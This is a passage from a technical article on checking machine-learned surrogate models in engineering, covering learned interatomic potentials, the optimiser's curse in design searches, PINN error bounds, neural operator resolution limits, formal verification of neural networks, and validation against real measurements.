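Usman and colleagues tested one crystal at one temperature, so the ranking may differ for other crystals or temperatures. Stability also does not guarantee accuracy, because a stable simulation could still give the wrong spacing between atoms or the wrong rate of diffusion. The researchers had no million-step DFT simulation to compare with, since one would take about 230 days at 20 seconds per step.

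### Why the direction of an error matters

One reason that force error is a poor guide to stability is that it leaves out direction. A force error that pushes an atom the way it is already moving adds energy to the system. An error against the motion removes energy, and an error at right angles to it does neither. The true energy of the simulated system therefore changes at the rate

Σ vᵢ · (F̂ᵢ − Fᵢ),

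where vᵢ is the velocity of atom i, F̂ᵢ is the predicted force and Fᵢ is the true one.

*The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics* (Kang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares two simulations of 474 atoms where lithium metal meets a battery electrolyte. Both simulations started with the same atomic positions and total kinetic energy, but with the atoms moving in different directions. After 0.25 femtoseconds, the largest force error was 11.6% greater in one simulation than in the other, yet the errors in that simulation had done 36.1% less work.

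They also studied a simpler system, a weight on a spring, that shows how small errors can add up instead of cancelling. The true force was −1.18x, where x is the distance from the resting position. The surrogate predicted −x + b, and the program occasionally measured the true force and reset b to match it. If the last reset took place at x₀ and matched the force exactly, the error afterwards is

(−x + b) − (−1.18x) = 0.18(x − x₀).

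This error always points in the direction the weight has moved since the reset. The work it does is 0.09(x − x₀)², which is positive whether the weight moved left or right. In 16 runs, the force error stayed within a preset tolerance between measurements, but by the end the true energy had risen by 52% on average. Most of this increase came from the mismatch in stiffness, and the rest from small errors that remained at the resets.

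### How wrong can a simulation with tiny errors be?

In principle, it can be almost completely wrong. At a fixed temperature T, a system of atoms spends its time in different configurations according to the Boltzmann distribution,

probability of x ∝ exp(−E(x)/kT),

where k is now Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, kT is about 26 meV. The properties that engineers want from a simulation are usually averages over this distribution, so the important question is whether a learned potential with small errors produces nearly the right distribution.

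Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, proved that it need not. They measure the difference between two distributions by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let d be the number of coordinates, three for each atom. For a broad class of true potentials, there is a smooth learned potential such that, for some positive constants a and c and any large enough d,

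- the average energy and force errors are both below exp(−ad), and
- the total variation distance between the learned and true distributions is at least 1 − exp(−cd).

This potential matches the true energy except in a region that the real system hardly ever visits, where it is too low. Suppose the real system spends a fraction 10⁻¹² of its time in that region, and the learned potential makes the energy there 40kT too low but is exact everywhere else. For 149 atoms, that error is about 0.27kT per atom. The average energy error is only 4 × 10⁻¹¹ kT, and a million random test configurations have a one-in-a-million chance of including one from the region. But the learned potential multiplies the region's weight by e⁴⁰, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁷, so a configuration drawn from the learned distribution is about 235,000 times more likely to be inside the region than outside it.

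A simulation might take a very long time to find such a region, and the theorem does not bound that time. Ananth and Yue also proved a result about simulations of limited length, in which the learned potential reproduces the energy and force of every training configuration exactly but surrounds each one with a small well. A simulation that starts from a training configuration stays trapped for a time that grows exponentially with d. The wells cover so little of the true distribution that fresh test configurations would almost certainly miss them. The potential's long-run distribution is nearly correct, but no simulation of practical length would reach it.

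These worst-case results prove that such potentials exist, but not that training tends to produce them. Ananth and Yue leave open how often similar failures occur in practice. Real learned potentials also have more structure than the theorems assume. Most add up contributions from each atom's surroundings and give the same energy when the whole system is rotated.

Under further assumptions, the paper shows that the distribution can still be wrong in potentials of this form, because small errors per atom add up. Suppose one crystal structure is more stable than another by 1 meV per atom, but a learned potential gets this difference wrong by 2 meV per atom, so it favours the other structure by 1 meV per atom. For a single atom, this hardly changes the odds. For 1,000 atoms, the difference is 1 eV, or about 39kT, and the odds in favour of the wrong structure exceed 10¹⁶ to 1. The error per atom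 is the same in both cases, so a potential can do well in tests on small systems and still be unsuitable for large ones.

If the learned energy is within δ of the true energy for every possible configuration, the total variation distance between their Boltzmann distributions is at most 2δ/kT. Guaranteeing a distance below 0.1 with this bound requires an error of no more than about 1.3 meV for the whole system, while current potentials are typically off by a few meV per atom. This requirement is stricter than necessary, since adding a constant to all the energies would not change the distribution.

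The long-run distribution will be accurate if the potential meets a less demanding condition. It must be accurate where the real system spends its time, and it must never make the energy much too low elsewhere. Adding a repulsion formula helps prevent falsely low energies when atoms come too close together, but a false energy well can also occur where all the distances between atoms look normal.

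### The optimiser's curse

In a design search, the engineer's choice of candidates changes the inputs. Suppose a surrogate scores 100 equally good designs, and its errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. On average, the design with the highest score will look about 2.5% better than it is. The surrogate is correct on average, but the engineer builds the design it overestimates most. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

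Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, give a limit on its size. Let e be the predicted score of a design minus its true score. They assume that e has a mean of zero for every design and is sub-Gaussian, which means that for every number t,

E[exp(te)] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2).

Roughly speaking, large errors are then no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a search picks the highest-scoring of N designs, it overestimates the chosen design on average by at most

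2σ √(ln N).

A standard argument gives this bound. Let M be the largest of the N errors, or zero if they are all negative. For any positive t,

exp(t E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ 1 + N exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (N + 1) exp(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and choosing the best value of t gives E[M] ≤ σ √(2 ln(N + 1)), which is at most 2σ √(ln N) when N is 2 or more.

For N = 10,000, the bound is about 6σ, so a surrogate with σ = 1% might overestimate the winning design by up to about 6% on average. If all 10,000 designs were equally good and their errors were independent and normal, the average overestimate would be about 3.9%. The bound grows slowly with the size of the search, from 4.3σ for 100 designs to 7.4σ for a million.

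Under the same assumptions, the bound also limits how much worse the chosen design is than the best one available. The chosen design's predicted score was at least as high as the best design's, so its true score can fall short by at most the difference between their prediction errors, and the best design's error is zero on average.

The assumption about the errors is essential because a search that can move outside the training data may find a region where the surrogate greatly overestimates every design. The σ measured on a test set is then a poor guide to the error of the design the search selects.

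### Why R² cannot limit the loss

Developers often report R², the share of the variation in true scores that a surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true scores from their mean).

Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can have an R² arbitrarily close to 1, the value for a perfect surrogate, and still lead engineers to choose the worst available design.

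For example, suppose 10,000 designs have true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. A surrogate predicts every score exactly except that of the worst design, which it scores at 1.01 instead of 0. The sum of squared errors is 1.02 and the sum of squared deviations is about 833, so R² is 0.9988, but a search for the highest predicted score selects the worst design. A random test set of 100 designs has a 99% chance of missing this design. As in the earlier problem, an average hides a rare large error, but the search makes the problem worse because it favors designs whose scores the surrogate overestimates.

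A surrogate can also have a large test-set error and still choose the best design. One that overestimates every design's score by exactly 10 has an R² of about −1,200 but always picks the best design, because a search needs only the right order and a constant error doesn't change it. Ma and Zhao show that a surrogate's choice is within a given tolerance of the best in every possible set of candidates only if the surrogate never reverses the order of two designs whose true scores differ by more than that tolerance.

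### Checking the designs that the search selects

Testing a surrogate on random designs before a search can greatly underestimate the risk that the search will select a design the surrogate overrates. Suppose the surrogate seriously overrates 1% of designs. A set of 100 random candidates has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them, and in the worst case the search selects one whenever the set contains any.

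Ma and Zhao therefore recommend an audit that imitates the search:

1. Draw a set of candidates in the same way as the real search will.
2. Let the surrogate choose its favourite.
3. Evaluate only that favourite with the simulator or experiment.
4. Repeat with new sets and count how often the favourite falls short of its prediction by more than the tolerance.

If 300 rounds pass without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of the surrogate's choices fail. To be equally confident from checking random designs, engineers who search among 100 candidates at a time would have to show that the surrogate overrates fewer than one design in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 checks without a failure. The audit result applies only to the surrogate and search they tested, so they have to repeat the audit after retraining the surrogate or changing how they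 generate candidates.

The experiments used machine-learning design tasks, not physical ones. Two tasks were to choose settings for conventional learning methods, and the third was to choose among 15,625 neural network designs. Ma and Zhao had the true score of every candidate, so they could calculate exactly how far each surrogate's choices fell short of the best candidate.

They compared 432 surrogates under six conditions (three tasks, each with two kinds of training data). One version of the audit measured how often a random new candidate beat the surrogate's top-ranked candidate by more than the tolerance. The rank correlation between this rate and the surrogates' actual losses, which would be 1 if both put the surrogates in the same order, was 0.89 to 0.99 with very large audits and 0.80 to 0.94 with audits of 120 rounds. For R², the correlation was 0.59 to 0.80 on the two settings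 tasks, but only 0.38 and 0.33 on the neural network designs. A very large audit comes close to repeating the search whose result it predicts, so the 120-round figures better indicate the audit's practical value.

Two surrogates built the same way show why the audit is necessary. Each overrated about 25% of random candidates. When they were used to choose from sets of 1,000 candidates, one never led to a seriously overrated choice and the other always did. Selection can also be harmless even when a random test gives poor results. Some surrogates based on decision trees or nearest neighbours overrated up to a third of random candidates, but their failure rate in selection fell to zero as the sets grew.

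Surrogates can still be useful for design. On the neural network task, screening with an audited surrogate and checking each choice found designs in the top 1% with a 25th as many true evaluations as random search. After accounting for training and auditing the surrogate, the saving was still a factor of 14 over a campaign of 100 designs. In another test, which used a biased surrogate without checking it, the search's predicted score was 0.43 but the actual score was 0.34.

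Ma and Zhao conclude that engineers may use a surrogate's predictions to choose what to try next, but should base the final result only on true evaluations. They also warn against adding those predictions to the data as if they were measurements, because the data can then appear to confirm the surrogate's mistakes.

### A stellarator search that left the data

The curse can be severe in physical design. A stellarator is a fusion device that uses twisted magnetic fields to hold a hot plasma in a ring. Its designers begin by choosing the shape of the plasma's outer surface. *CHORD* (Cadena and Merlo, 2026) describes this shape with 81 numbers and uses a surrogate to predict the magnetic field's properties from them. On 509,000 held-out shapes, the surrogate was 96.8% accurate at predicting whether a shape met the design limits. The data came from histories of optimisation runs, so many of the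 held-out shapes were probably very similar to training shapes.

Cadena and Merlo used the surrogate in an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best candidates it has found. After 300,000 surrogate evaluations, they checked 50 of the resulting designs with the simulator. When the search varied the 81 numbers directly, the simulator's calculations failed to converge for all 50 designs.

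The surrogate gave these failed designs a score of −4.73, where lower is better, while the best of about a million acceptable designs in the data had a score of −3.91. The failed designs were also 27.6 standardised units from the nearest training design, compared with about 1.2 between neighbouring training designs. A failure to converge does not prove that no plasma of that shape could exist, but it leaves the surrogate's score unsupported.

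The same search method did much better when it varied 16 numbers instead of the original 81. Cadena and Merlo had trained a network to compress acceptable designs into these 16 numbers and rebuild them, so varying the numbers produced designs that resembled the training data. All 50 designs from this search were acceptable when simulated. The two searches also had different starting points and step sizes, so the change of coordinates may not explain the whole difference. Other methods that varied the original 81 numbers had up to 88% of their designs accepted.

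Searching with the compressed coordinates did not remove the curse entirely. Another test started from 30 of the best training designs and used the surrogate to guide small improvements. The predicted score improved by about 0.18, but the simulator's scores were about 0.34 worse than the predictions, which wiped out the gain. On held-out shapes, the surrogate's root-mean-square error was only 0.032. If its errors had been normally distributed with a mean of zero and that standard deviation, the bound for a search over 10,000 designs would be about 0.19. The search had probably found places where the surrogate was less accurate than on the held-out shapes, or where its errors mostly had the same sign.

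A tiny error can also make a design unacceptable when the design lies right at a limit, as the best-looking ones often do. When Cadena and Merlo aimed for the limits in one of their methods, only 4 of 50 designs passed the check in the simulator. The other 46 all violated a limit on plasma stability, although the surrogate's errors in that quantity were only around 0.001. With a safety margin of 0.01, all 50 passed.

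### A laser-fusion search that held up

In laser fusion, lasers compress a small fuel pellet, and the result depends strongly on how the laser power varies over a few nanoseconds. In *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate on simulations from a dataset of one million. Its average error was 1.4% across 12 outcomes, such as the energy released. They also trained networks to propose a laser pulse for a desired outcome, using the surrogate to judge the proposals during training.

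The researchers began with 60 pulses that already performed well and asked for 10% more energy from the fuel without more laser energy. For each pulse, a network proposed 20 new ones, and the researchers ran the one with the highest predicted gain in the full simulator. With the better of two networks, the average gain was 17.74%, and 86% of the selected pulses exceeded the 10% target.

Several features of this search probably helped. The surrogate's errors can distort a choice among 20 candidates much less than a search over hundreds of thousands of designs. If 1.4% is a fair estimate of σ for the energy released, the bound is about 5%, well below the average gain. The researchers also rejected pulses whose shape differed too much from the original. When they instead optimised 12 pulse parameters directly against a surrogate, the search often left the range of the data, and the predictions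 became unreliable.

Average accuracy again did not indicate which model was more useful. The other network was slightly more accurate at producing pulses with a requested outcome (2.01% error in the full simulator, compared with 2.07%), but the pulses it selected improved the energy released by only 2.79%.

The simulator that checked the pulses is itself a simplified, one-dimensional model of the implosion. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues also adapted their method to 300 real laser shots, training on 70% of them and testing on the rest. The error in the outcomes rose to 8.8%, and the surrogate used to judge those outcomes had its own error of 8%. The test used only past shots, and the researchers leave firing new pulses to future work.

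## How is a learned model verified?

Engineers verify a simulator by checking that its error shrinks at a known rate as they refine the calculation. Most neural networks have no such known rate. Developers can still train a network on a problem with a known answer, measure how closely its output satisfies the governing equations, or prove that the network has a particular property for every input in a region.

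### Verifying a simulator

A simulator calculates its solution on a mesh, which is a grid of points or cells, and replaces derivatives with differences between neighbouring values. If the points are a distance h apart, a common formula for the second derivative is

[u(x + h) − 2u(x) + u(x − h)] / h² = u″(x) + h²u⁗(x)/12 + …

The largest error term is proportional to h², so halving the spacing should divide the error by about four. More generally, the error is roughly Chᵖ, where C is a constant and p is the order of accuracy. In code verification, engineers check that the program achieves the order that the mathematics predicts. They measure it with

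p = log₂ [(error at spacing h) / (error at spacing h/2)].

If halving the mesh spacing cuts the error from 0.08 to 0.02, the observed order is log₂(0.08/0.02) = 2. If the error fell only to 0.04, the order would be 1, and a program that should be second-order would probably contain a bug, unless the mesh was still too coarse for the expected rate to appear.

Measuring the error requires an exact solution, which realistic equations rarely have. The method of manufactured solutions therefore starts with a chosen solution and works out the equation it satisfies. For the equation −u″ = f, an engineer can choose u = sin(πx), work out that f must be π² sin(πx), give the program this f and compare its output with sin(πx). For more complicated equations, the engineer substitutes the chosen solution into the equation and adds the remainder as an extra source term.

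*A High Order Stabilized Solver for the Volume Averaged Navier-Stokes Equations* (2022) points out that a manufactured solution need not be physically realistic, but must be complex enough to exercise the whole code. A straight line would be a poor choice in the example above because its second derivative is zero everywhere, so the test could miss a mistake in the second-derivative term.

The observed order needs some interpretation because it can differ from the scheme's nominal order. *Numerical scheme for solving the nonuniformly forced cubic and quintic Swift-Hohenberg equations* (2020) describes a second-order scheme that reached an order of about 4 in one of two tests because errors cancelled. *OpenSBLI* (2016) tests schemes of orders 2 to 12. The twelfth-order results departed from the expected rate, probably because the error had become as small as the computer's rounding error.

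Code verification uses idealised problems. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a realistic problem, where nobody knows the exact answer. The usual method is to solve the problem on several meshes and apply Richardson extrapolation. If the error is Chᵖ, the results at spacings h and h/2 differ by Chᵖ(1 − 2⁻ᵖ), so

error at spacing h/2 ≈ (result at h − result at h/2) / (2ᵖ − 1).

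Suppose a simulator gives drag coefficients of 0.336, 0.312 and 0.306 on three meshes, each twice as fine as the last. The differences are 0.024 and 0.006. Their ratio is 4, so the order of convergence is 2. The estimated error on the finest mesh is 0.006/3 = 0.002, and the extrapolated drag coefficient is 0.304. A shock wave or other sharp feature can keep the error from shrinking at the expected rate, so engineers use three meshes instead of two.

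### Convergence and seed studies

Developers usually verify a learned model only by measuring its error on separate test data. Jakeman and colleagues consider this insufficient, because a single error value does not show how the model responds to more data or a larger network. They recommend adapting the method of manufactured solutions to learned models by training the model on data from a known function and testing it at other points of that function.

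The known function can be another model of the same type with randomly chosen parameters. The model being tested can then represent the function exactly, so a large error must come from the data, the training or the code. For neural networks, it is better to compare predictions than parameters, because networks with different parameters can compute the same function.

Jakeman and colleagues also advise developers to retrain with different training samples and random seeds, and to track the error as the data and model grow. They recommend repeating these tests on realistic benchmarks. If a full study would take too many resources, developers should at least test with the amount of data and model size they intend to use.

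Suppose a network's error is 4% with 1,000 training cases, 2.8% with 2,000 and 2% with 4,000. Each doubling divides the error by about √2, so the error is roughly proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of cases. Halving the error therefore takes four times the data, and reaching 0.5% would take about 64,000 cases. Doubling the data to 8,000 cases should reduce the error to 1.4%. If the error instead stays at 2% with both 8,000 and 16,000 cases, there are several possible causes.

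| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The network is too small | See whether a larger network has a lower error |
| Training stops at a poor solution | Try other seeds, training settings or longer training |
| The data are noisy | Repeat some simulations or measurements with the same inputs |
| An important input is missing | See whether the errors vary with a quantity left out of the model |
| The code has a bug | See whether the stall also occurs with a simple known function |

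When developers generate data from a known function, they can rule out noise and missing inputs as reasons the error stalls. If the error stalls only on the real data, those causes become more likely.

The seed study shows which changes in error are larger than the variation between seeds. If five seeds give errors between 1.7% and 2.3% with 4,000 cases, a fall from 2% to 1.9% with 8,000 could easily be due to chance. Even if the error has stopped falling, 2% may be low enough for the model's purpose.

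### Why most networks have no known rate

The order of accuracy of a finite-difference formula follows from the formula itself, but a neural network's error is harder to analyse because it combines three sources. Even the best network of a given size may not match the true function, a limited dataset may not identify that network, and training may not find it.

Much of the available theory concerns the first source. *Prediction error certification for PINNs* (2025) explains that such theorems guarantee that an accurate network exists but give no information about the trained network. Training can settle on a less accurate network, so the error may stop falling even though a better one exists.

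There is also no standard way to refine a network. An engineer can refine a mesh by halving its spacing, but a developer has to decide how a network's width, depth and training time should change as the data grow, and these choices can affect the convergence rate.

Jakeman and colleagues note that convergence theory is established for some learned models, including Gaussian processes, certain polynomial models and some methods for learning operators. For instance, the coefficients of a polynomial fitted by least squares solve a set of linear equations, so training finds the best fit apart from rounding error. Developers of these models can compare the observed convergence rate with the predicted one, much as they would for a simulator.

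### Networks trained to satisfy equations

A physics-informed neural network takes a position, and often a time, and returns the solution at that point, such as the temperature. Developers train it to satisfy the governing equation at many sampled points, so it may need little or no simulation data. The amount by which its output û fails to satisfy the equation is the residual. For the equation −u″ = a, the residual is

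r = −û″ − a.

The residual is an attractive check because calculating it doesn't require the true solution u. But how tightly a small residual limits the error depends on a stability constant, which measures how strongly the equation can amplify a disturbance.

For this equation, the constant is easy to derive. Suppose that the residual is never larger than ε on an interval of length L, and that û is wrong by at most δ at the two ends. The error e = û − u satisfies −e″ = r. Compare it with the curve

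w(x) = δ + εx(L − x)/2,

which satisfies −w″ = ε. The difference w − e is not negative at either end and never curves upwards, so it cannot be negative in between. The same argument works for −e. The error is therefore at most the highest value of w:

|û − u| ≤ εL²/8 + δ.

The stability constant here is L²/8. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) used bounds of this kind to check networks that predict a whole solution from a given function a. The table shows the largest values in the domain. The equation above is Poisson's, and the Helmholtz equation adds a term that allows resonance.

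| Equation | Residual | True error | Guaranteed limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 0.11 | 0.0031 | 0.016 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 2.9 | 0.0049 | 0.37 |
| Helmholtz, one dimension | 0.28 | 0.0007 | 18 |

The one-dimensional Poisson bound is about five times the true error, which may well be good enough to use. The Helmholtz bound is correct, but it is about 26,000 times the true error, which makes it useless.

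The reason is resonance. The Helmholtz equation is −u″ − κ²u = a, where κ is a constant. If the residual contains a wave of frequency ω, the corresponding error is the residual divided by ω² − κ². When this difference is 0.01, a residual of 0.01 corresponds to an error of 1. The bound has to allow for this worst case, even though the tested network had little error at frequencies near κ.

The bound also requires the largest residual over the whole domain, whereas training measures it only at sampled points. *Estimates on the generalization error of Physics Informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2020) accounts for the gaps with a second term, which gives roughly

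error ≤ stability constant × (residual at the training points + error from sampling only those points).

Hsiang and colleagues instead calculated bounds on the residual that hold at every point, including those between the samples. Each calculation took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor.

If the solution changes over time, the stability constant can grow with it. Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, derive upper and lower limits on the error for systems whose state is a list of numbers, such as the sizes of several infected groups. Suppose that neighbouring solutions separate at a rate of at most μ, the residual is at most ε and the starting state is exact. The error after time t is then at most

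ε(e^(μt) − 1)/μ.

With ε = 0.001 and μ = 1, the error bound is 0.0017 at t = 1 but 22 at t = 10. If μ is −1, neighbouring solutions converge and the error never exceeds 0.001. These bounds hold only while both the true and predicted solutions stay in the region where μ was established.

For chaotic systems, the upper limit soon becomes too large to be useful, but the residual can still reveal a failure. Hsiang and colleagues tested a network on a chaotic equation by repeatedly using its output as its next input. The guaranteed limit on the residual stayed below 10 for eight steps, then rose to around 100,000 by about step 11. The upper and lower limits remained close together, so the rise came from the network, not from a loose calculation. The predicted values still looked moderate, so a simple range check might have missed the problem.

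### Learned operators and grid resolution

Hsiang and colleagues tested neural operators, which are networks that turn one function into another. For example, an operator might take the permeability of the ground at every point and return the water pressure. The best-known type, the Fourier neural operator, splits its input into waves and multiplies the low-frequency ones by learned factors. Because these factors apply to frequencies rather than grid points, the same network can run on a coarse or a fine grid.

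Developers often claim that such a network can be accurate on a grid finer than any in its training data. If so, they could save a great deal of computation by training on coarse simulations. *Emulating spatially extended systems using Fourier Neural Operator* (2026) presents this ability as following directly from the design.

Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) tested the claim on three standard problems in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*. A finer grid has more closely spaced points and lets the data contain a wider range of frequencies. A grid with 16 points can represent at most eight full waves across its width. On that grid, 13 waves look exactly like three, which is called aliasing.

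The researchers tested changes to the grid and to the frequency range separately. First they removed the high frequencies from all the data and changed only the grid. Then they kept the grid fixed and changed the range of frequencies. Fourier neural operators made large errors in both tests and often predicted high-frequency patterns that were not in the data. When the grid and frequency range changed together, the error on the equations of fluid flow varied about tenfold between grids, but it varied much less on the other two problems.

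Networks trained only on data were more accurate than those trained with any of the tested penalties for violating the governing equation. A design that filters out high frequencies avoided aliasing but could not predict detail finer than its training data. Training on a mixture of coarse and fine grids worked much better, even when most of the data were coarse.

Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, proved that no method trained on a coarse grid can predict accurately on a finer one in every case. They constructed a simple set of problems where one example is enough to learn the correct output at every training grid point. But the output between those points can be anything, so every method, however much coarse data it is trained on, has a substantial error on a finer grid for some problem in the set.

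The obstacle disappears if the outputs are smooth. Suppose that the true and predicted outputs on an interval of length 1 never have a slope steeper than c, and that the training grid has N evenly spaced points. Subedi and Tewari's result then gives, for mean squared errors,

error on the finer grid ≤ 2 × error on the training grid + 8c²/N².

If c is 1 and N is 100, a network with zero error on the training grid has a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.028 on any finer grid. This limit depends on the training grid and stays the same however fine the new grid is.

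Some newer designs also seem to do better on grids finer than the training grid. *DyMixOp* (2025) reports that several versions of its operator kept low errors on such grids, while the error of a Fourier neural operator stayed high on one problem and grew on another. Developers therefore need to test each operator at the resolutions engineers will use, against reference solutions at those resolutions.

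Comparing a learned operator's outputs on different grids is not enough to verify it. Refining the grid can at best bring the output closer to what the trained network would give on an infinitely fine grid, which still contains all the errors from training, whereas refining a simulator's mesh brings its result closer to the exact solution of the equations. If an operator gave the three drag coefficients in the earlier example, Richardson extrapolation would again return 0.304, even if the correct value were 0.350.

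### Proofs about every input in a region

Testing checks a neural network at individual inputs, while formal verification tries to prove a statement about all the infinitely many inputs in a region, such as "for every speed between 100 and 200 metres per second, the output stays below 0.6". The result is a proof, a counterexample or, if the computer runs out of time, no answer.

Many networks consist of weighted sums and units called ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Consider a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

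y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5).

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. The first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y must lie between −0.5 and 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because they don't account for both units depending on the same x.

Splitting the region at x = 0.5 solves the problem. If x is at most 0.5, the second unit is zero and y = x, which is at most 0.5. If x is larger, both units are active and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. So the output never exceeds 0.5. A network with 300 such units could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, so practical tools use bounds to eliminate most of them.

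#### Aircraft collision avoidance

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its original design used a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft hardware. Researchers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs describing the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft.

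*Reluplex* (2017) explains that earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a wrong answer for a case between the simulated ones. Even if none of the simulations had failed, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about two in a million, and only for encounters of the same kind.

The Reluplex tool checked ten properties. It proved that 42 networks would never report "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. For another property, over four and a half days of computing produced proofs for 41 networks and no answer for four. The tool also found an input for which one network contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to correct this by retraining.

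One property failed for 35 networks, but the developers later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks were biased towards repeating their previous advice, and the property did not account for this bias. A proof or counterexample is less useful when the property misstates which behaviour is acceptable.

#### What current tools can prove

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The set includes 186 ACAS Xu problems, some of which originally took days to solve, with a limit of 116 seconds each.

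Problems from other engineering applications include a group on networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. The properties to be checked include limits on how much the estimate may change when some readings shift by 5% to 40%. Seven tools settled all 62 problems in this group, proving 45 properties and refuting 17.

The largest network, which recognises images, has 138 million parameters. The best tool proved all 18 of the network's properties, but each property covers only small changes to a chosen image, not every image the network might receive. Much smaller networks can also be hard to verify. On a set of 60 problems involving such networks, selected partly for their difficulty, the best tool settled only 38.

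Verification tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to support a claimed counterexample. The winner had one such case, and the runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, had none.

A proof may also not hold for the deployed network, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and the network rounds every calculation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the precision or order of a computer's calculations and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a mechanism, but rounding could still push an output over a limit if the output is very close to it.

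#### The network and the world

A proof establishes what the network will output but doesn't show that the output is physically accurate. For example, engineers might prove that a surrogate never predicts a stress above the safe limit for any load in a given range. If the surrogate underestimates stress, the real part could still break, and the proof would make the surrogate look safer than it is.

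The property to be proved can include some physics if the equations are simple enough to write down. One group of problems in the competition uses networks that choose settings for an electricity grid. The researchers added the power balance equations and equipment limits to the network, so a proof shows that the predicted settings violate these constraints by no more than a set tolerance. The best tool settled 68 of the 69 problems and proved the property in 62 of them. These proofs show that the network's predictions are consistent with the grid equations within that tolerance, but not that the equations describe the actual grid correctly.

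A proof about a neural operator also has to cover the space between grid points. Hsiang and colleagues give an example in which a disturbance to the input is zero at all eight grid points but not between them. In a proof that considers only the grid, the input is unchanged, yet the operator's output rises by 0.1 everywhere. Their method avoids this by setting limits on whole functions.

They applied it to a weather model with 572.5 million parameters and one set of starting conditions. In 3.64 hours of computing, they proved that the model's forecast for a July afternoon in 2023 did not exceed 47.24 °C anywhere in a rectangle covering California. The highest forecast at the grid points was 47.19 °C, so the limit was very tight. The proof does not establish how hot California actually became that afternoon.

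## How is a learned model validated against reality?

Engineers validate a learned model by comparing its predictions with independent measurements, allowing for the uncertainty in both, and then estimating its error in conditions where they have no measurements.

### The chain of errors

A surrogate adds its own error to its simulator's, so the total is at most the sum of the two:

|surrogate − reality| ≤ |surrogate − simulator| + |simulator − reality|.

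Suppose the true drag on a part is 100 newtons and the simulator gives 108. A surrogate within 1% of the simulator predicts between about 107 and 109 newtons, so it is 7% to 9% off. Testing it on held-out simulator runs measures only the 1% error. A surrogate ten times as accurate would still be about 8% off, so at some point it makes more sense to improve the simulator than the surrogate.

Learned interatomic potentials have the same problem. Developers train them on quantum-mechanical calculations and usually test them on more calculations of the same kind. Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) call this a "training-evaluation circularity" in *UniFFBench*. They used six potentials to simulate minerals from a collection of about 1,500 and compared the results with measured structures. Even the best potentials had density errors above the 2–3% that they consider acceptable in practice. Two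 further potentials, trained on much more data, completed every simulation but were still off by 5.3% and 6.9% on average.

Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RealPDEBench*, measured how the choice of training data affects a model's error on real measurements. They recorded four kinds of flow in water tunnels and one kind of flame, and simulated each experiment with the same settings. They then trained ten networks on simulations, on measurements, or on simulations followed by measurements, and tested them on measurements at new settings. Training on measurements instead of simulations cut the error by 9% to 79%, depending on the network and the system.

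For flow around a foil, the average error was 5.1% after training on simulations, 2.6% after training on measurements and 2.1% after training on both. The simulations were therefore useful despite being inaccurate, but three of the ten networks did slightly worse with both than with measurements alone. Part of the benefit of real data may come from networks learning quirks of the measuring equipment.

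### Planning a validation

A validation has four main steps:

1. State what the model is for, which quantity matters and how large an error is acceptable.
2. Measure that quantity in conditions that represent the intended use, keeping the data out of training, tuning and calibration.
3. Run the model for the conditions of the experiment and compare the results, allowing for uncertainty in both.
4. Estimate the error in the conditions of use, where there may be no measurements.

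Engineers should set the acceptable error before they see the comparison, or they may be tempted to accept whatever error they find. The right limit depends on the decision the model will inform. Jakeman and colleagues give the example of a sea-level rise forecast that has to be precise to within 1%, and note that aerospace design may demand much greater precision. The type of error to measure also depends on the model's use. Engineers who use a surrogate to find the best design should measure how far its choice falls short of the true best. A surrogate used to assess risk has to get the average and spread of the outcomes right.

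Accuracy on one quantity is weak evidence of accuracy on another. In Mannan and colleagues' tests, a potential called ORB completed every simulation and was among the best at predicting density, but its errors in the minerals' elastic constants were consistently above 80%. *Benchmarking neural surrogates on realistic spatiotemporal multiphysics flows* (2025) similarly reports that surrogates with high correlations missed totals over the whole flow and important short-lived structures.

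For validating a model, ASME prefers experiments designed for that purpose over historical data. Old test reports often leave out details that the model needs as inputs, such as the exact shape of the specimen or the turbulence of the incoming air. If engineers have to guess these details and the model's predictions don't match the measurements, they cannot tell whether the guesses or the model is wrong.

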